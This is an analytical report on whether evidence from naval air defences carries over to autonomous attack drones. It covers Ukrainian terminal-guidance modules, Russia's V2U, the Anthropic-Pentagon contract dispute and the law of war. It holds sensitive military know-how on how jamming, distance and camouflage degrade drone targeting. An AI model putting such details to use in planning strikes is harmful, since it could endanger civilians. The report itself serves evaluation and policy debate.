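The table excludes the three American F-15Es lost over Kuwait on 2 March 2026 because it is not yet clear that a land-based system shot them down. CENTCOM first blamed Kuwaiti air defences, which could have meant Patriot, since Kuwait has bought that system. Suspicion soon moved to a Kuwaiti fighter. A former fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the survival of all six crew members suggested that heat-seeking missiles with small warheads had hit the aircraft from behind.

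According to AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, later reports pointed to a single Kuwaiti F/A-18, which may have fired three missiles while responding to Iranian drones. *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (Binnie, 2026) calls the single-fighter account uncorroborated. It also reports that Iranian pilots claimed on state television in June that their raid on an American base had caused the confusion, though they had an obvious interest in taking credit.

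No official finding on who fired, or why, appears to be public. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reported in late September that the misidentification was not yet fully explained. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* attributes the losses only to friendly fire, citing CENTCOM. Fighters can make such mistakes. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) quotes a CENTCOM statement that an American F-16 went down on 4 December 2026 because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft".

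## Whether the evidence carries over to drones and ground combat

Patriot's failures in 2003 came partly from a change of setting within air defence. Moving from air defence to a drone that searches for vehicles on land is a much bigger change. Yet people often cite the long service of Phalanx and similar weapons as a reason to trust such drones.

Some argue that because machines have chosen and fired on targets for more than 40 years, and navies still rely on them, armies can trust more automation elsewhere. Nathan Wood, who studies the ethics of war, makes a careful version of this argument in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026). He notes that the usual definition of autonomous weapons includes the close-in guns on most navies' ships, and that armed forces have used many such weapons lawfully for decades. He concludes only that a blanket objection to autonomous weapons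 fails, not that every new one works.

The stronger conclusion needs three more assumptions. The first is that the new weapon fails in the same ways as the old one. The second is that the two weapons are used in overlapping conditions, because a failure rate is an average over conditions. If a gun at sea has never been used near tractors, its record gives no upper bound on how often similar software would fire at one. The third is that the new crew has about as much time and information as the old one, because the record reflects how the weapon and its crew performed together.

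Two cases from Ukraine show that a good record can carry over badly to new conditions. The American company Skydio built its X2 reconnaissance drone to US military requirements from the early 2010s, with Iraq and Afghanistan in mind, where jamming was minimal. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 CSIS paper based on dozens of interviews, reports that Russian jamming shortened the drone's range and broke its radio links. Experts interviewed for *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) put the accuracy of Excalibur, a guided artillery shell, at 70 per cent before Russian jamming and 6 per cent at the height of Ukraine's 2023 offensive. At those rates, the average number of shells needed per hit rose from between one and two to about 17.

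Nothing in the drone or the shell had broken, and the crews could at least see that they were losing contact with the drone or missing the target. If software mistakes a tractor for an armoured vehicle, the crew may see no sign of the error.

### Defending a ship and searching on land

| Condition | Gun defending a ship | Drone searching for vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Target signature | Fast object closing on the ship | Shape, heat or sound of a vehicle |
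| Bystanders | Few at sea, and crews can often keep them away | Drivers, farmers, medics and residents |
| Clutter | Waves and weather, worse near a coast | Trees, buildings, wrecks and smoke |
| Deception | Chaff and other decoys | Dummy vehicles, camouflage and hiding in towns |
| Communications | Console wired to the gun | Radio link that hills or jamming can cut |
| Activation time | Varies, but always around one ship | Varies, while the drone crosses new ground |
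| Means to stop an attack | Switch on the console | Radio command, if the link works |

Whether the evidence carries over depends most on the target's signature. An anti-ship missile has to fly fast towards the ship to hit it, so Phalanx can look for behaviour that the enemy can't easily avoid. A supply truck drives like any other truck, and it may be an ordinary civilian one. Wood notes that Russia and Ukraine have both used civilian vehicles for supplies, medical evacuation and assaults. Even software that recognised every make of truck perfectly couldn't identify which ones were carrying ammunition. Civilians on the ground also don't carry transponders that identify them as harmless.

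Activation time matters because a moving drone keeps encountering new objects. A hypothetical drone that flies at 30 metres per second for 20 minutes and inspects a strip 500 metres wide covers 18 square kilometres. If there are five civilian vehicles per square kilometre, it inspects 90 of them, and if its software wrongly flags 1 per cent as military, it makes an average of 0.9 wrong flags per flight. If the area also contains two enemy vehicles and the software recognises 90 per cent of such vehicles, it makes an average of 1.8 correct flags. A third of the vehicles it flags are therefore civilian. A Phalanx gun in automatic mode for the same 20 minutes on the open sea may encounter no harmless objects.

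One advantage of drones over ship defences is that waiting is less dangerous. A ship under attack by a supersonic missile may have six seconds to decide, and a miss can sink it. A drone looking at a parked truck can often circle for a better view, refer the decision to an operator or fly home, so its users can demand much more certainty before an attack. Users lose this advantage if they send a drone that can't return and program it to hit the best target it has found before its battery runs out.

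### The Harpy

The Israeli Harpy drone has been able to find and attack land targets by itself since the early 1990s. It searches an area for radar signals and dives at their source. Just Security considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

Evidence from ship defences carries over fairly well to the Harpy. Like Phalanx, the Harpy looks for one measurable physical property, and engineers can test on a range how reliably its sensor picks out particular signals. Few civilians own a radar, so the Harpy also encounters far fewer harmless objects that resemble its target than a drone hunting trucks would.

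The Phalanx accidents are relevant too, because a weapon can follow its rule correctly and hit something its users never meant to attack. Wood warns that radar-homing missiles may strike civilian radar stations. A drone could also attack a friendly radar, as an American pilot mistakenly did in 2003 by firing at a Patriot battery.

The evidence about crews carries over less well. A Phalanx operator can check the ship's other sensors and hold fire when a friendly helicopter approaches. A Harpy's users make most of their decisions before launch, when they choose the area and the signals to look for, so they need to know where every friendly and civilian radar will be for as long as the drone is searching. A good record of hunting radars would support trust in another radar-hunting weapon, but would be weak evidence that a weapon that recognises tanks by sight is reliable.

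### Drones that follow a chosen target

Most of the automation in Ukraine's attack drones begins after a person has picked the target. The typical weapon is a first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot steers through its camera. Russian units often protect valuable vehicles with jammers that cut the pilot's radio link within about 200 to 300 metres. Ukrainian companies therefore sell modules that fly the drone for the last part of the flight. Each module has a small computer and often a camera.

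With the widely used VGI-9 module, the pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target in an enlarged part of the video and locks on to it. The module then steers the drone into the target. CSIS reports that the pilot can still make small corrections if the link is still working. Because a person has chosen the individual target, such a drone would count as semi-autonomous under the American directive.

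Experiments on operators are more relevant to piloted drones than the record of automatic air defences is. A drone pilot has to recognise something in a poor picture within seconds, like the people who identified partly hidden aircraft in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment. If the software also suggests targets, the pilot may trust its suggestions too much, which is known as automation bias.

A module can also lose the right target after the pilot has chosen it. Kostiuk and colleagues explain that basic modules follow a patch of contrast in the picture, while more advanced ones recognise types of object. A contrast tracker following a dark truck past a dark barn might lock on to the barn instead. A radar can make a similar error by swapping the tracks of two aircraft, but with a drone there may be nobody able to correct it.

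At 25 metres per second, a drone takes 20 seconds to fly the last 500 metres. In that time a truck at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 280 metres, perhaps into a village. If the link is working, the pilot might notice and steer away, despite signal delays of up to two or three seconds. Automated guidance is most useful when jamming has cut the link, but the pilot then can't stop the attack.

Radio jamming doesn't affect a fibre-optic cable, so a pilot steering a drone through one can stay in control until impact. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's Artificial Intelligence Committee, told Euromaidan Press that Russia's fibre-optic drones had proved far more effective than AI-based targeting. Jamming alone is therefore not proof that a weapon has to finish an attack without a pilot. But a cable limits how far and where a drone can fly, so it can't replace automated guidance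 everywhere.

### Hit rates in Ukraine

CSIS gives the most widely quoted figures. Automated guidance raises the share of successful strikes from about 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent, according to several people in the Ukrainian armed forces and industry. CSIS calls this a three- to fourfold improvement, but its ranges imply a factor of between 3.5 and 8. Kirichenko (2025), in an article for the US Army War College, reports a rise from 30–50 per cent to about 80 per cent. CSIS gives the same 30–50 per cent for highly skilled pilots flying by hand, so pilot skill may explain the difference between the two baselines.

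Other figures have even weaker support. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet, cites the British broadcaster Forces News for the claim that AI makes inexperienced operators up to four times as effective. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* quotes a Russian Telegram channel that credits the Hornet, a Ukrainian drone, with a success rate above 80 per cent. The channel has little reason to promote a Ukrainian drone, but it might exaggerate the threat to get better defences.

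| Source | Without automated guidance | With it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | 10–20% | 70–80% | Interviews with soldiers and companies |
| Kirichenko | 30–50% | About 80% | Article, no trial described |
| UNITED24 Media | Not given | Up to four times as effective | Figures cited by Forces News |
| RBC-Ukraine | Not given | 10 of 10 | First launches in a unit's test |
| Modern Ghana | Not given | Above 80% | Russian Telegram channel |

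The test in the fourth row comes closest to a military trial. RBC-Ukraine, citing Le Monde, reports that a frontline unit tested TFL-1, a module from the company The Fourth Law that guides a drone over its last 400 to 500 metres. The first 10 launches all hit. At 95 per cent confidence, this result rules out only hit rates below 74 per cent, so it is consistent with the CSIS range but can't show that the module does better. These early launches may also have been easier than later combat missions.

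None of these comparisons assigned drones to missions at random. A unit might save its expensive modules for easy, valuable targets, which would exaggerate the benefit, or for heavily jammed ones that a pilot could not hit by hand, which would hide some of it. The CSIS figures also come from an early stage of adoption. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a per cent of the nearly two million it built that year. Trench Art, a site that covers the war, dates large-scale use on FPV drones to 2025 and on longer-range, fixed-wing drones to 2026.

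Even so, the direction of the effect is believable. Several independent accounts agree on it, and the mechanism is obvious, since a drone that steers itself doesn't need a radio link at the end of its flight. A pilot quoted by Reuters, in a story relayed by The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*, thought he could not have hit a target 20 kilometres away without the guidance. The report says the target "appeared to be" a Russian tank.

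A hit rate measures whether the drone reached the object the pilot selected, not whether the pilot selected the right one. Suppose pilots choose the wrong vehicle 5 per cent of the time. Per 1,000 launches, raising the hit rate from 15 to 75 per cent increases hits on wrong vehicles from about 8 to 38. But pilots also need fewer launches. If they stop after destroying a fixed number of vehicles, one hit in 20 is on a wrong vehicle with or without the guidance. Drones that lose contact and crash in random places may also hurt people, and better guidance should reduce that. The published hit rates are evidence of reliability in the last 500 metres of flight, but they contain almost no information about the choice of target.

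Trials of navigation have the same limit. The American company Shield AI told CSIS that its V-BAT reconnaissance drone had flown successfully on a Ukrainian range against seven powerful jammers. Ukrainian forces then flew it 95 kilometres into contested territory, where it found an air defence battery for rocket artillery to strike. ZIR System, a Ukrainian maker of guidance modules, cites a flight of about five kilometres that returned to its starting point without satellite navigation. One flight without a failure rules out only failure rates above 95 per cent. The companies themselves reported these results, and none of the flights measured how often software mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one.

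### Recognition in changed conditions

A drone that chooses targets by sight needs software that has learned from example images what a tank or a truck looks like. The software can do well on new images that resemble the examples and badly on others. If most of the examples show dark vehicles in green fields, it may have learned to rely on a contrast that disappears under snow. A person who had seen tanks only in summer would probably still recognize one in snow, but testers can't assume that the software will.

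Distance alone can make a target harder to identify. In an image 1,280 pixels wide that covers a 30-degree view, a 7-metre tank seen from the side is about 56 pixels long at 300 metres, 17 at one kilometre and 8 at two kilometres. A 5-metre tractor is 12 pixels long at one kilometre. At that size, mud or a branch can hide the features that distinguish a tank from a tractor. CSIS reports that recognition ranges have grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and up to two in the best conditions. Locking on from further away keeps the drone outside the jammers' range for longer, but the pilot or the software has to choose the target from a less detailed image.

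According to its maker, ZIR's software can recognise infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery and tanks, lock on from a kilometre away, and hit vehicles moving at up to 64 kilometres per hour with a precision of about 90 centimetres. VGI-9's maker says it works against targets moving at up to 80 kilometres per hour. But a Ukrainian drone operator told Euromaidan Press that the AI targeting his unit had tested was "raw, unfinished tech" that struggled with vehicles on uneven ground. He may have used a different or older product. Both accounts could also be true of the same product, if the maker tested it on a road and the operator used it on a cratered field.

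CSIS says AI spots decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, yet it also lists both among the things that confuse recognition software, along with fog, rain, snow, darkness and dense towns. Its explanation is that engineers keep retraining the software as Russian forces change their methods. Old test results are therefore less useful, because both the software and the enemy's methods may have changed.

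The problem extends to navigation and to the drone itself. Skydio's camera navigation system at first worked only below 30 metres, because the camera could see too few ground features from higher up. Engineers later raised the limit to 300 metres. Kostiuk and colleagues found that companies tune guidance modules to particular airframes, so soldiers can't swap them in the field. They also found little AI on ground robots, partly because fighting keeps changing the terrain that the software would have to learn. They caution that future wars are unlikely to repeat Ukraine's geography, climate or countermeasures.

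These accounts show that conditions matter, but not how much, which a controlled experiment could measure. Researchers would place the same ten military and ten farm vehicles in a field, fly the same module past them at three distances, and repeat the flights in fog, in snow and with camouflage nets, changing one condition at a time. They would count the military vehicles the module missed and the farm vehicles it wrongly flagged. No such results appear to be public for the modules used in Ukraine. Without them, a hit rate from a clear day over open fields is a poor basis for predicting what a drone would attack near a foggy village.

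### The V2U

Russia's V2U is the closest known case in this war to a drone that searches for its own targets. Ukrainian intelligence described it as autonomous after Russia deployed it in February 2025. According to Just Security, it reportedly uses AI to find, select and attack targets without an operator, even where jamming blocks radio control.

How much Russia's V2U drone does without an operator is uncertain. Bondar and Mande write in a 2026 CSIS article that nobody has fielded a drone that handles the whole sequence by itself, and that Russia has come closest with the V2U. Later in the article, they write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The two statements may differ in what they count as selecting a target. The same problem came up in 2021, when a United Nations report raised the possibility that Turkish Kargu-2 drones had attacked retreating forces in Libya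 without a data link to an operator. The manufacturer disputes that the drone was autonomous.

Very little of the older evidence applies to the V2U. The statistical rules still apply because they hold for any series of independent trials, as does Scharre's warning that copies of the same software can repeat the same mistake. Patriot's misclassification of the Tornado is also relevant as an example of the errors that overly broad target criteria can cause. But Phalanx never had to search for trucks among civilian traffic during its years at sea, and experiments on operators can't predict mistakes that operators have no chance to catch.

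Russia was willing to deploy the V2U, but that doesn't prove the drone chooses targets well. Outsiders don't know how many V2Us Russia has launched, how many found a target or what instructions they carried. Even with a full list of what they hit, investigators would need to know what the drones had been told to attack. Destroying a civilian van would be a failure of reliability if the software had made a mistake, but not if Russian forces had told it to attack vans.

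### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic, an American AI company, fought publicly over the reliability of such weapons. The military was already using Anthropic's Claude models for intelligence analysis and operational planning. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "any lawful use", but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which it defined as those that take humans out of the loop entirely.

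In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) sets out the company's position as its chief executive. He supports partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine and accepts that fully autonomous ones may prove critical for defence. But he considers today's most advanced AI systems "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He adds that such weapons need safeguards that don't yet exist, and that the Pentagon had not accepted an offer of joint research to make the systems more reliable.

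The Pentagon replied that it had no intention of removing humans from targeting decisions (Nolan 2026, *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a 'liar' with a 'God complex'*). Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, accused Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, of wanting to control the military personally. The accusation reflects a serious argument that elected governments, rather than suppliers, should decide which lawful weapons an army uses. Amodei agrees that military decisions belong to the Pentagon, but does not think this obliges a company to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe. The two sides could not agree on a text, and Anthropic complained that new contract language "made virtually no progress" on its two exclusions (Fortune 2026).

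In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company challenged the designation in court. A federal judge in San Francisco struck down one version of it in August as unlawful retaliation. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld another version by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority took seriously the Pentagon's fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

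Anthropic is mainly worried about unintended engagements, and the Pentagon about missed ones. Both concerns are legitimate, and testers could measure them by counting how often a model picks a wrong target and how often it refuses or stops during a mission. Neither side's public statements include such figures. The court rulings don't provide this evidence either, because the judges were deciding whether the government had acted lawfully, not how well AI identifies targets.

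Amodei's claim also concerns only large, general-purpose models. Ukrainian drones mostly run small programs trained to recognise a few kinds of object, and Phalanx follows fixed rules. The success or failure of one of these kinds of system is weak evidence about the others, so a supporter of autonomous weapons can't refute Amodei by pointing to Phalanx.

### Whether such weapons can be lawful

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty to ban and regulate autonomous weapons, doubts that better testing would be enough. Its *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* argues that these weapons would struggle to tell civilians from combatants because they can't understand subtle signs of human intention. It also argues that it would be hard to hold anyone responsible for what they do because their workings are opaque, and that biased algorithms could harm some groups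 more than others.

Wood replies that the law of war regulates attacks rather than machines. A bomb can't tell soldiers from civilians, yet using one may be lawful. He also doesn't think a weapon needs to know what people intend, because soldiers who surrender have to show it clearly, for example by laying down their arms and raising their hands, and software can learn to recognise those gestures. Where fighters look like civilians, he would have a weapon hold fire until someone takes part in the fighting.

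Wood illustrates his case with an enemy headquarters in a city. Five to ten civilians work inside, and a few dozen more in the office building next door. A bomb would kill everyone in the headquarters. An armed drone that recognises uniforms would kill the soldiers and three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a broom for a rifle. Wood argues that if the bomb is lawful, the drone must be too, and that the attacker may even be obliged to use the drone.

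The legal logic is persuasive, but it depends on knowing the drone's error rate. An attacker can expect three to five civilian deaths only if someone has tested the drone in similar buildings with similar people. The drone also has to stay inside the right building, because if it strays next door, it could kill more civilians than the bomb.

Wood is also too confident about older weapons. He writes that missile defences target objects that can only be hostile by definition. An enemy missile is hostile by definition, but the software can mistake other objects for one, as it did with the Tornado. Wood also expects weapons that reliably recognise particular equipment to make fairly predictable mistakes. Many mistakes in air defence were predictable, but the people in charge failed to predict them.

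Human Rights Watch has a stronger case about weapons that attack people than about those that attack vehicles. A tank looks much the same whatever its driver intends, while a man with a rifle may be a soldier, a guard or someone trying to surrender. But the group gives reasons to expect errors but no measured error rates, so it can't rule out that some weapon could be accurate enough in some settings. Wood accepts that many uses would be unlawful and that a commander has to know what a weapon does poorly. Both sides would need the same test results to judge a particular drone in a particular place.

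### Fielding in stages

Bondar and Mande want the United States to start experimenting with autonomy now, in its own exercises, and to study after each mission how the weapons behave and where they fail. They argue against waiting because Russia learns from every engagement. An exercise can provide better evidence than combat about whether a weapon picks the right target, because the organisers know what every vehicle on the range is. But it provides worse evidence about how the weapon handles deception, since the people playing the enemy may not think of the tricks a real enemy would use.

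An army could begin by letting a drone search for and flag targets while people make every decision from independent information. The drone would record every vehicle it passed, including those it did not flag. Ruling out a wrong-flag rate of 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 civilian vehicles without a mistake. The hypothetical drone that passes 90 vehicles per flight would reach that number in 34 flights, although repeated sightings of the same tractor are not independent trials. A 1 per cent rate would become apparent much sooner, because the drone would wrongly flag almost one vehicle per flight. Reviewers would also have to search the footage for enemy vehicles that the drone missed.

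Geographic limits reduce the number of harmless objects a weapon meets. Suppose that scouts have just seen the two enemy vehicles, and commanders confine the same drone, with its 1 per cent error rate, to the surrounding 4.5 square kilometres. It now inspects about 23 civilian vehicles instead of 90, and the civilian share of its flags falls from a third to about 11 per cent, even though the software is no better. If the enemy vehicles have left, every flag is wrong, and the drone has about a one-in-five chance of flagging at least one civilian vehicle. The limit therefore needs an expiry time that matches how fast the targets can move.

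Before using the drone in a new region, an army would need to test it again on local vehicles, in local weather and against current camouflage. This test can be much smaller than the first if it only has to detect a large change. If the drone wrongly flags none of a hundred local civilian vehicles, its true error rate could still be almost 3 per cent, so the test can't confirm a rate of 0.1 per cent. But if the rate had jumped to 5 per cent, the drone would wrongly flag at least one of the hundred vehicles more than 99 times in 100. The army would have to repeat the test whenever the seasons change, engineers retrain the software or move it to another airframe, or the enemy disguises its trucks in a new way.
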